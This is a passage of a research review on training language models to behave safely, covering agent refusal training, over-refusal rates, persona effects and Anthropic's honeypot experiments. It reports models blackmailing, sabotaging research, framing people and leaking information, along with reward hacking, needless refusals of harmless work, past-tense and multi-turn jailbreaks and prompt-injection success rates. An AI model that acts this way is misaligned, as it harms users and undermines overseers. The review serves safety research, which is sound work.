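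Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, had better results with reinforcement learning on about 2,000 agent tasks. At each step, the model plans, may write out a safety check, and then calls a tool, gives an answer or refuses by calling a special refusal tool. A judge model compares pairs of complete attempts at the same task and rewards the safer and more appropriate one. The table shows results before and after training on benchmarks that the models had not trained on:

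| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Prompt injections that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 30% → 18% | 84% → 79% |

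The same training had different effects depending on where each model started. Qwen2.5-7B became safer, while the overcautious Phi-4 became more useful and less safe. A developer who wants only the safety gain would have to adjust the data or the reward for each model.

Results also vary widely by chance between training runs. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-7B training six times, and the models refused between 75% and 94% of harmful tasks. The untrained model had refused 74%, so a developer who trained once and got the lowest result would have concluded that the training did almost nothing. The drop in completed tasks was probably due to chance too, since the repeated runs completed 92% on average.

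Training didn't harm Qwen2.5-7B's ordinary tool use; its accuracy on a multi-step test rose from 21.0% to 28.5%. This result may differ from AgentAlign's because the judge scores complete attempts at harmless tasks and can mark down a needless refusal. But the models and training methods also differ, so the two results don't show which difference matters.

Some failures that look like gaps in the data may occur because the model has no clear way to refuse. When Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o their instructions and the refusal tool, without training it, its refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0% to 92%, but it also began to refuse 19% of harmless tasks. Trying this takes little effort, so it makes sense to do it before collecting thousands of examples.

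*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* found that the safety gains from training on agent tasks mostly survived later helpfulness training. The danger in those tasks came from how the agent acted, not from a malicious request.

### Adding tools that the model never needs

Real agent tasks take a lot of work to build because each needs an environment that responds to the model's calls. Kutasov and colleagues tried a change that takes much less work. They gave the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4 some supervised training, then applied reinforcement learning with several mixes of safety tasks. The original tasks covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or jailbreak attempt in the user's message, with a short system prompt or none.

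For some of these tasks, the researchers added tool definitions and more varied and complex system prompts. In some of the new prompts, they tried to describe a situation in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable. They left the users' messages unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task, and a person was always talking to the model, so the altered tasks still looked little like the honeypots.

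Models trained on a mix of original and altered tasks improved faster on the honeypots, by a small but significant margin. Perhaps the altered tasks taught the models to keep applying their usual standards when tools are present, even though they never practiced using tools.

This kind of variation takes little work in reinforcement learning because no one has to write answers and the original scoring rule usually still works. Someone should check the exceptions, since a system prompt that gives a good reason to help can change the right answer. It takes more work in supervised fine-tuning, where each new system prompt may need a new response.

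The experiment doesn't show which addition helped, because the tools and the system prompts changed together. Faster improvement also doesn't prove that the final model would be safer, since longer training on the original tasks might achieve the same result. The method adds only new contexts for familiar decisions, so a model can't learn from unused tools whether to accept being replaced, or which of two records it may change.

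### Matching the style of the other training data

Much smaller differences in format can matter when developers fine-tune a model on data with a narrow style. *When Style Breaks Safety* compared 2,134 harmful requests with versions that lacked phrases such as "create a list of". Of 36 models, 32 answered more requests with the phrases than without them. The phrases that led models to answer more requests were also more common in the models' training data, at least for the OLMo models, whose data is public.

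The researchers' fine-tuning experiment put 50 safety examples among 10,000 harmless instructions in one style. They also ran it with more styles and on two more models. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests in the same style as the fine-tuning instructions. The last row uses Dolly, a public dataset of about 15,000 varied instructions, and tests the original harmful requests.

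| Style of the fine-tuning data | No safety examples | 50 ordinary safety examples | 50 in the matching style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News stories | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |
| Dolly (mixed) | +41.6 | −3.7 | −4.5 |

Only the matching examples kept the model at least as safe as before in every row. They made up about 0.5% of the data in the single-style experiments and did little harm to the model's ability to write in the new style. But ordinary safety examples did nearly as well for lists and for the varied Dolly data, so matching matters most when one unusual style dominates the fine-tuning and less when the data is varied. For example, a hospital that trains the health assistant on thousands of discharge letters should write a few dozen safety examples as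 requests for discharge letters.

### The past-tense gap and its repair

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) showed that simply rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense could defeat refusal training. GPT-4o answered 1% of direct harmful requests unsafely, but gave at least one unsafe answer to 88% of them when the researchers tried 20 past-tense versions of each. The models are now old, but the attempt to repair one of them is still useful because it measured both the benefits and the drawbacks.

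The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, always with the same one-sentence refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. They kept the number of refusals fixed and varied the amount of ordinary conversation around them:

| Refusals as a share of the data | Ordinary conversations, approximately | Attack success, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
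| Before fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to close the gap, and the improvement carried over to requests outside the training data. But closing the gap completely raised over-refusal from 3% to at least 22%. Increasing the share of refusals beyond 5% did not improve safety further and nearly tripled over-refusal.

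The repair data had two weaknesses that probably made this side effect worse than necessary. The fixed refusal gave no explanation, and Kim and Kim later found in experiments that stock refusals increase over-refusal. The data also had no harmless past-tense questions matched to the harmful ones, so the model had little help in telling a question about history from a disguised request.

### Long conversations and long inputs

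Conversation length can make a model safer or less safe, depending on what the earlier turns contain. Sun, Liu and Weng gave agents the same 400 harmful requests after zero to 20 ordinary tasks. All seven models were least safe when the harmful request came first. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely on 6% of the requests at the start of a session and on 58% after 20 tasks. For the largest Gemma model, the figures were 83% and 92%.

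Conversations that an attacker steers have the opposite effect. *MUSE* (2025) reports that single harmful prompts succeeded 1.4% of the time on average against five models, while two multi-turn methods succeeded 6.0% and 13.4% of the time. With the stronger method, the success rate rose from 0% to 41% against Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0% to 1% against Claude 3.5. In *MultiBreak* (2026), attacks succeeded more often as conversations lengthened from two to six turns. Newer models can still have this weakness, especially in low-resource languages.

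"Long conversation" is therefore too broad a value for a coverage map. The data should include harmful requests that open a session, ones that follow ordinary work, and ones that emerge gradually. The third group may not need to be large, since *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) used about 900 safe multi-turn conversations to make two 8-billion-parameter models more resistant to gradual attacks. Developers can also train a separate moderator on conversations. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trained one on human-labeled dialogues, and it reduced attack success by 51.2%, though this doesn't show how training the assistant itself on the same data would affect it.

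There is less evidence on long inputs. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded agents' tasks with 1,000 to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models then refused more often and others less often, so a developer can't predict whether refusals will rise or fall without testing the model.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examined harmful aims that a model could discover only by combining passages from a long text. The 15 frontier models tested generally refused when a user stated the aim openly, but refused less often when they had to infer it, particularly in longer texts. They could often combine harmless passages correctly, which suggests that the problem lay in applying safety training to what they inferred. More reasoning helped to a limited extent.

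Adding long inputs without regard to their content may not help. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) added long questions about Wikipedia articles to the safety training of Qwen2.5-7B. The model became slightly more helpful, but its harmfulness score ended at 0.05 instead of 0.03. Such questions are mostly harmless, so the experiment doesn't show whether long harmful examples would have worked better.

### Which formats to add first

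Formats differ in how much harm a failure can cause, how well experiments support adding them, and how much the data costs. A developer who has already given the model a clear way to refuse could add them in this order:

1. Real tool calls, beginning with tools whose effects are hard to undo. Each harmful task needs a harmless partner that uses the same tool, and some tasks should become dangerous only partway through.
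2. Unused tool definitions and varied system prompts, attached to existing chat requests. The evidence for them is thinner, but they require little new writing.
3. Conversations with the harmful request at the start, after ordinary tasks, or spread over several turns.
4. A few dozen safety examples in any style that dominates the rest of the fine-tuning data. This moves to the top of the list for anyone adapting a finished model to a narrow task.
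5. Long documents. It is better to test these before writing much data, since nobody has clearly shown which long examples help.

The fine-tuning data can leave out small rewordings, such as a change of tense, until a test shows they matter, because there are too many to cover in advance.

Certain patterns in test results suggest that a format is missing:

| Pattern | What the data may lack |
|---|---|
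| The model writes a refusal and makes the harmful call anyway | Harmful requests with tools available |
| The model rarely makes unsafe calls, but also avoids tools on harmless tasks | Harmless tool use |
| The model is safe after ordinary tasks but not at the start of a session | Harmful requests as the first task |
| Attack success rises in one style after fine-tuning | Safety examples in that style |
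| The model understands a long document but ignores the harm it implies | Harmful aims that the model has to infer |

Counting what the training files contain can reveal a gap before any test does. ToolSafety, a public dataset for training safer agents, has 15,569 conversations. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) kept only those with at least one tool call and valid definitions for the tools involved, which left 6,234. Some of the excluded conversations may be useful refusals, but a developer who needs examples of safe tool use should plan with the smaller number.

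## Which personas to include, for the model and for the user

The persona axis in the health assistant's coverage map includes both who the user claims to be and the model's role. These need separate treatment because they cause different failures. A new role can make the model behave less safely, while a detail about the user can make it refuse a harmless question or miss a danger specific to that person.

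### Safe behavior can depend on the model's name and role

In the name-swap test on research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI was called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues chose the other names at random, so the difference probably doesn't come from one name with sinister associations.

They found a related gap in models trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The models answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think", even when the fine-tuning data included good examples of Claude's values. The gap persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore learn to describe a well-behaved character without fully adopting that character.

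Assigned personalities have a similar effect. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 3.3% of the time without a persona, 17.3% when the system prompt assigned one, and 5.9% when five sample dialogues conveyed the personality instead. Five neutral dialogues lowered the rate to 2.8%, so the dialogues themselves probably made the model slightly safer.

Roles can also cause needless refusals. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), one Llama model answered a survey about abortion stigma as 627 personas. It failed to give a valid answer in at least one of three attempts for 60.0% of personas aged 15 to 18, but for only 6.6% of those aged 19 to 24. Declining to speak as a minor may be defensible. But race gives no reason to refuse, and the model also failed for 75.0% of personas whose race was listed as "Other", compared with 8.1% of white personas.

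### The persona selection hypothesis

Under the persona selection hypothesis of Marks and colleagues, a model learns many characters in pretraining, and each fine-tuning example is evidence about which of them the assistant is. To predict an example's effect, a developer should ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious in other ways, and models trained to do this have gone on to express a wish to harm people. When users in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, the same answers no longer suggest malice, and the broader misbehavior doesn't appear.

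On this view, examples of Claude behaving safely are weaker evidence about how an AI with another name would behave. Training on descriptions of a character can also change a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

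In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente suggest instead that narrow harmful training leads to broad misbehavior because the model partly loses its ability to tell characters apart and keep each one consistent. If so, the model hasn't simply switched to a worse character, and showing it a better one may not be enough. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that harmful training also weakens some features of the model's internal activity and that reactivating them can restore good behavior, which could fit either explanation.

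Some safe behavior doesn't seem to depend on the assistant character. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document about making a biological weapon, with no user or assistant, the model always changed the subject. They suggest that training might add something like a content filter, which would work whichever character the model was simulating. Refusals of the most extreme requests may therefore be more likely to persist when the model's role changes than judgments about blackmail or sabotage, though this comparison is only suggestive.

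The hypothesis also leaves open whether a model has motives outside any character. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Evans guesses that most sophisticated goal-directed behavior works through personas, but that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring rule) may not. Evans also found that adding good data could make a misaligned model look almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misbehavior often returned when prompts resembled the harmful training data. A good persona on the usual test prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the bad one.

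### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Models may take their idea of an AI partly from science fiction, so developers can train them on different stories. Kutasov and colleagues had a language model write stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on general chat examples. It misbehaved significantly less on the honeypots than a model trained only on the chat examples, although the stories weren't about blackmail or the other kinds of misbehavior the honeypots tested.

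A later set had about 12,000 stories and 30 million tokens. Many described ordinary but difficult conversations with users. The narration showed why the AI acted as it did and how it handled the situation, for example by setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism. Training on these stories together with the documents about the constitution reduced blackmail and other honeypot misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with training on the documents alone.

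It isn't clear which part of the stories matters. Kutasov and colleagues think the emphasis on psychological health is important, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well. Some of the gain could also come from the extra training text the stories add. A fairer test would compare equal amounts of three kinds of story: ones that narrate the AI's reasons, ones that show only its good actions, and ones about kind humans.

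### OpenAI's test with role prompts

Training can also make a model harder to push into a harmful role. In June 2026, OpenAI published a test of this by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They compared a model trained partly on examples that reward traits such as truthfulness and caution with a compute-matched baseline, a model trained with the same amount of computing but without those examples. Before each test conversation, they added a prompt that gave the model a role. The table shows average scores on five health and mental-health evaluations, where higher is better:

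| Role prompt | Baseline | Trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical persona | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Persona giving forbidden mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical persona | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical persona lowered the baseline's score by 64% and the trained model's by 26%. The trained model lost 0.132 fewer points (95% confidence interval 0.052 to 0.212). The helpful persona raised both scores by about the same amount, so the training didn't just make the model ignore role prompts. The baseline with a helpful prompt scored higher than the trained model with no prompt. A good system prompt may therefore be enough where the developer controls it, and training matters most where someone else can replace it.

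The test used only three personas, all related to health, which was one of the subjects in the trait training, so the test doesn't show how the model would respond to a harmful role in law or finance. The trained model also refused more often in everyday conversations, 2.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Other checks showed improvements even where neither model refused, but Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't separate out refusals in the persona test.

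### When the user's situation should change the answer

Some facts about a user change what a safe answer is, and models often fail to use them. Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, told six models that the user was a teenager. Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsuitable answers to 43 requests about substance use or sexual content. But 80% of its answers to 75 ordinary requests for films and series were unsuitable, often because it recommended titles rated for mature audiences. All six models did worse on the ordinary requests, by 15 to 80 percentage points.

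Replacing one neutral word in those requests with a word such as "explicit" cut Qwen's rate of unsuitable answers by 57 points, mainly because the model began to refuse. Some difference is reasonable, since the new word changes what the user is asking for. But Qwen had the user's age in both versions and seems to have acted on it mainly when another word signaled danger. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, gave many more unsuitable answers after the change.

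Telling a model the user's age range and how to respond to it reduces some failures. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and simulated teenagers, based on scenarios written by clinicians. A system prompt that gave the user's age range and explained how to keep teenagers safe cut the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. The rate of encouraging emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the rate of failing to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Because the prompt combined the age range with detailed instructions, the test can't show the effect of the age range alone.

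The teenager's behavior mattered too. When the teenager pushed back against a chatbot's limit, failures on mental-health diagnosis rose by 11.8 points without the prompt and still rose by 9.9 points with it. Training data that varies users' ages but makes them all cooperative would not cover this behavior.

A grader who sees only the request could reward an answer that is dangerous for a vulnerable user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate health and financial advice from three leading models. The advice scored 5 out of 7 for safety when the rating model had no information about the user, and 3 out of 7 when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable user. The gap didn't close when the requests included details that people said they would disclose.

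### When it shouldn't

Details that have no bearing on the answer can also change how often a model refuses. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, gave four small open models 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Saying that the user was a defense lawyer or worked for a supreme court made three of the models refuse 2 to 20 times as often. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, almost never refused. With real court documents in English, the supreme-court introduction raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0%. The effect varied by language. Apertus-8B's refusal rate on these documents rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German.

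Credentials can also make models too trusting. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that endorsements sway models more when the endorser claims greater expertise. Developers therefore can't correct for the effect of credentials just by making the model more or less willing to help experts.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that stating that the user was Black instead of white raised Gemma-3-12B's probability of refusal by 7.5 points. It also reports that writing in dialect almost eliminated refusals, but most of that drop seems to have come from removing the profile that stated the user's race. Nearly all the refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The model evaded 630 of about 2,200 requests when the user said he was Black. With no profile, it evaded 116 when the instruction was in African American English and 95 when it was in standard English. The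 dialect was limited to one sentence written for the experiment, so the result is weak evidence about people who use it throughout a conversation.

Disclosing a mental health condition can make an agent less useful to the user. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, added a short biography to agents' tasks, with or without the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Claude Opus 4.5's score on harmless tasks fell from 59.5% without a biography to 50.7% with an ordinary one and 44.6% with the disclosure. Harmful tasks also succeeded somewhat less often, but the effect of the disclosure wasn't consistently reliable. Comparing only biographies with and without the disclosure would have missed the larger drop caused by the biography itself.

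Refusing can harm the people these safeguards are meant to protect. Participants in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) who had sought mental-health support from chatbots found mistaken refusals invalidating, and one wanted the model to ask what a person meant before refusing. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) also warns that a refusal can leave a child worse off. Data for vulnerable users should therefore include responses that ask clarifying questions and offer practical help.

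There is little evidence that training on varied users would reduce these differences. The user studies above tested finished models, so they show where the problems are but not whether more varied data would fix them. In the closest training result, Jagadeesh and colleagues found that trait training improved mental-health scores even when it excluded health conversations, but they didn't compare different users making the same request.

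### How to sample personas

Developers can first decide which details about a user should change the answer. For example, a safe dose depends on age, but the assistant should explain a prescription whatever the user's race. They can then write each request in several versions that differ only in the user's profile, including one with no profile. When the profiles differ only in irrelevant details, the target answers should be equally helpful.

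The mix of requests matters as much as the number of personas. If 180 of the health assistant's 200 examples with teenage users involve self-harm, the model could learn to treat every teenager as in crisis. Similarly, it could learn to comply with any request containing the word "nurse" if 180 of the 200 examples with nurses are legitimate requests. Giving every group a similar mix of harmful and harmless requests removes these shortcuts, even if real traffic is less balanced.

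For credentials, the examples should separate what a user claims from what the system has confirmed:

| Request | No credential | User claims to be a nurse | Hospital login confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual dose of a common medicine | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Another patient's prescriptions | Decline | Decline and explain how to log in | Help if the nurse is treating that patient |
| Altering a record to hide a mistake | Decline | Decline | Decline |

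From the first row, the model learns that a harmless question needs no credential and that offering one isn't suspicious. It learns from the last row that a real credential doesn't excuse a harmful act. Claims that call for more care, such as a user saying they are 14, are different because wrongly believing them usually does less harm than wrongly believing that a user is a doctor.

User profiles should come from people who know the users. Kempermann and colleagues asked health and finance professionals to describe clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, using factors such as income, isolation and illness. Native speakers should write any text in dialect, since a few stereotyped spellings could teach the model a caricature.

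Simulated users need checking before they produce thousands of conversations. In *Personas Are Not People* (2026), one set of simulated people matched the direction of five out of six published effects, but matched none after a single sentence was added to their descriptions. Several wordings per persona are therefore safer than one. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) suggests testing each trait on one decision it should affect and one it shouldn't. For example, a taste for risk should affect which sales region a simulated user chooses, but not which phone case color.

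Developers can vary the name, job and tone of the model's persona while keeping the standard of behavior fixed. Some examples should assign a harmful role and show the model declining the harmful part, and others should assign a useful or fictional role that it plays fully. Without the second kind, the model might learn to treat every assigned role as suspect. The name-swap test suggests that this variation could help, but it doesn't show how many names or roles would be enough.

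## Training on reasons and principles instead of more cases

Each new language, format or persona adds cases to the training data, but some situations will always be missing. A model that has learned why an action is wrong might handle those situations without an example of each. After Claude 4's blackmail results, Anthropic tried both adding cases and teaching reasons, and Kutasov and colleagues report how several datasets changed Claude Sonnet 4's behavior.

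### Imitating the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the most direct remedy, which was to train on scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots. Claude wrote tens of thousands of these scenarios, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing system. A judge model discarded every response in which the AI took the unethical option, and the researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens.

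They then averaged Sonnet 4's rate of misbehavior over three honeypots, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime. Its pretraining ended before Anthropic published its blackmail study, so the model couldn't have read about the test. The rate fell only from 22% to 15%, although every training example showed an AI doing the right thing in a very similar situation. Choosing responses with the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning was even less effective, probably because that model evaluated such situations poorly.

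Next, they kept the scenarios and changed the responses. They added instructions to the system prompt while Claude wrote the responses, then deleted the instructions before training. In the best version, they told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and object openly to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. Training on these responses cut misbehavior to about 3%, and increasing the data to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

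The AI refuses to misbehave in both datasets, but it gives the refusal more thought in the one written with the extra instructions. In a sample response written without them, an AI that inspects fishing boats lists its goals and a rival system's faults at length, then rules out sabotage in two sentences. In a sample written with them, an AI facing an unfair performance comparison sets out its ethical obligations, then decides to finish its assigned work, document the problem and raise it through the proper channels.

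*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a finding that may parallel the weak result from filtering. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic transcripts of tool use made it leak information more often in a honeypot, and filtering the worst of the datasets didn't meaningfully reduce misbehavior. A filter that checks only the final action may miss other parts of a transcript that affect the model.

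### Advice to people facing dilemmas

The dataset that worked best looks much less like the test, because the user, not Claude, faces the dilemma. In each conversation, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks Claude for advice.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defenses should be allowed to disrupt the network without human approval. Attacks now move faster than staff can approve a response, but an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to pick a threshold because the decision needs people who know the grid and are accountable for it. It suggests approving some responses in advance and letting automation handle only actions that are easy to reverse.

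Three million tokens of such advice reduced misbehavior as much as 85 million tokens of honeypot data:

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misbehavior on three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, safe responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, safe responses with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
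| Advice | 3 million | About 1% |

Anthropic calls this a 28-fold gain in efficiency (85 million divided by 3 million). The advice model also did better in a broader automated audit of Claude's behavior than the models trained on either the smaller or the larger honeypot set. Kutasov and colleagues report that direct training on the honeypots had not improved results on that audit.

The model's reasoning in the blackmail test changed too. In one response after the advice training, the model considers five options, including blackmail and telling the company's leaders about the affair. It concludes that the company's decision is legitimate and that it should accept being replaced.

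Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods and no honeypots. The two models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

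### How Anthropic made the advice data

The data draw on the principles that Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out in *Claude's Constitution*. The pipeline has six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Have Claude invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
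3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and rewrite it to be more realistic. Drafts often had users introducing themselves by name or giving far more background than a real person would.
5. Generate a response, with a temporary system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section as well as possible.

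Kutasov and colleagues removed two of these steps, one at a time. Without step 4, the misbehavior rate was 2% instead of about 1%, a difference within the margin of error. Without step 6, the rate was 19%.

That 19% is barely below the 22% for a model with no advice data. The advice format therefore did almost nothing by itself, even though step 5 had already told Claude to follow the constitution. Nearly all the benefit depended on the final rewrite.

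Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) similarly recommends, based on work with Gemini 3 Flash, that teams on a budget save their best and most expensive model for critiquing and rewriting. Even when the first draft is bad, that model can produce a better answer by revising it than by answering in a single attempt, as long as it may rewrite the whole draft.

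### What made the difference

Anthropic thinks the reasons in a response matter more than the action it demonstrates, and the experiments support part of this interpretation. The two 30-million-token honeypot sets contain the same kinds of scenario and the same decision not to misbehave, yet the rate of misbehavior was 15% after training on one and about 3% after training on the other. The number of examples doesn't explain the gap, because the results were similar when Kutasov and colleagues cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

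However, the added instructions also told the model to be honest, follow rules and defer to people, so the responses probably differed in their plans and tone as well as their reasoning. To isolate the effect of the reasons, someone would have to delete only the justifications from the best responses and train another model on what remained. The context of a response seems to matter too. According to Kutasov and colleagues, putting a prompt that urges ruthlessness before highly aligned responses during training reduced misbehavior further, although the prompt gives no ethical reasons.

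It is also unclear how much of the advice data's efficiency comes from its distance from the test. The two kinds of data differ in who faces the dilemma, but also in how Anthropic produced the responses:

| | Response written with instructions | Response also rewritten against the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | About 3%, with 30 million tokens | No published result |
| Advice | 19%, with 3 million tokens | About 1%, with 3 million tokens |

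Filling the empty cell would settle the question. If honeypot responses rewritten in the same way also reached 1% with 3 million tokens, the efficiency would come from the rewriting. The results in the left-hand column suggest that distance may even be a disadvantage when the responses are mediocre, though the honeypot set there is ten times as large and its instructions were different.

Training on data unlike the test also makes the test score more informative, whether or not it makes training more efficient. When a model has trained on thousands of near-copies of a honeypot, a good score is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The same score after training on advice is better evidence of general improvement, because the model had to apply what it learned from conversations about other people's dilemmas to its own dilemmas during tool use.

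In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested whether any carefully produced data would have worked. They used Claude Opus 5 to write two datasets of advice and stories, each about 45 million tokens long. One drew on Claude's constitution and the other on a handbook about working carefully that contained nothing about values, but the two pipelines were otherwise nearly identical. They then trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, on each dataset for open models of up to 8 billion parameters.

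The constitution data made the models more resistant to jailbreaks and almost stopped them from leaking embarrassing information in an agent honeypot. The handbook data made them easier to jailbreak. The content about values therefore matters, not just good writing and repeated editing. The experiment doesn't show whether a model needs the reasons behind those values or only many statements and examples of them.

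Lowet and Kurzeja got the strongest protection by subtracting the effect of the handbook data from that of the constitution data. This raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and somewhat weakened coding and tool use. Training on principles still requires matched benign requests.

Google DeepMind's experiment provides some evidence that the recipe works outside Anthropic. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on single-turn advice conversations and tested it on four tasks that differed from the training data in length, tools or pressure:

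- As a therapist, avoiding agreement with a simulated client's delusions.
- Obeying constraints under strong pressure to perform.
- Handling an agent honeypot similar to Anthropic's.
- Resisting an auditor that tried for five turns to make it violate a trait.

The advice data improved results on all four, in some cases only slightly.

A model can also learn to give better reasons without becoming safer. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason about principles supplied with the request. When the models refused under attack, they more often cited a principle and offered an alternative, but their overall refusal rate didn't change significantly. Developers should therefore measure a model's behavior as well as the quality of its explanations.

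### Teaching the constitution through documents

If advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning, a developer could also teach the principles directly. Kutasov and colleagues did this by training the model on documents. They expected that once the model had a detailed picture of Claude's character, later examples of a few traits would bring out the rest. They also hoped to change what the model had learned about AIs in pretraining.

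To get variety, the researchers had Claude generate about 100 types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divide each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for doubting AI progress. Claude wrote several documents for each of the several thousand subtypes. A new instance of Claude then rewrote every document after checking it against the constitution, and a final scoring step removed the weak ones. Some documents were neutral about the constitution or critical of it, but any words they attributed to Claude had to comply with it.

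The documents that worked best either imitated ordinary web pages or discussed Claude's constitution openly, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. Documents that simply asserted that Claude, or AIs in general, follow the constitution worked less well.

#### Why documents taught the content better than chat

Kutasov and colleagues also converted each set of documents into chats, where a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the chats and made up less about it. On open-ended questions about values, which require applying that information, the documents had only a slight advantage.

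Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand the result, but their explanation is that models learn facts from documents in pretraining and learn how to use them mostly from chats. If a model sees the assistant confidently state something the model doesn't yet know, it may learn the fact, but it may also learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about this subject.

The documents don't have to look authentic to the model. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), the original Llama model rated many synthetic documents as highly artificial but still changed its beliefs after training on them.

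A model that can state its principles won't necessarily act on them. In Google DeepMind's work, early versions of Gemini could list the intended traits after document training but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Anthropic's results are more encouraging, since models with better recall of the constitution also blackmailed less. But those models differed in how many documents they had trained on, so better recall may not have caused the better behavior.

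#### The effect on blackmail

Training on a mixture of more than 300 million tokens, including some of the stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. Training on documents with more emphasis on positive stories reduced it from 65% to 19%.

That 19% isn't comparable with the 1% from advice data. The document experiments started from a base model that then received only a small amount of general chat training, while the advice experiments started from the finished Claude Sonnet 4. The 1% is also an average over three honeypots, while the 19% is for blackmail alone.

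#### Persistence through reinforcement learning

An improvement from documents is of little use if later training removes it. Kutasov and colleagues therefore prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model:

| Documents about the constitution | Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| No | General chat and agent data |
| Yes | The same general data |
| Yes | High-quality examples of harmless behavior |
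| Yes | High-quality answers about the model's values and beliefs |

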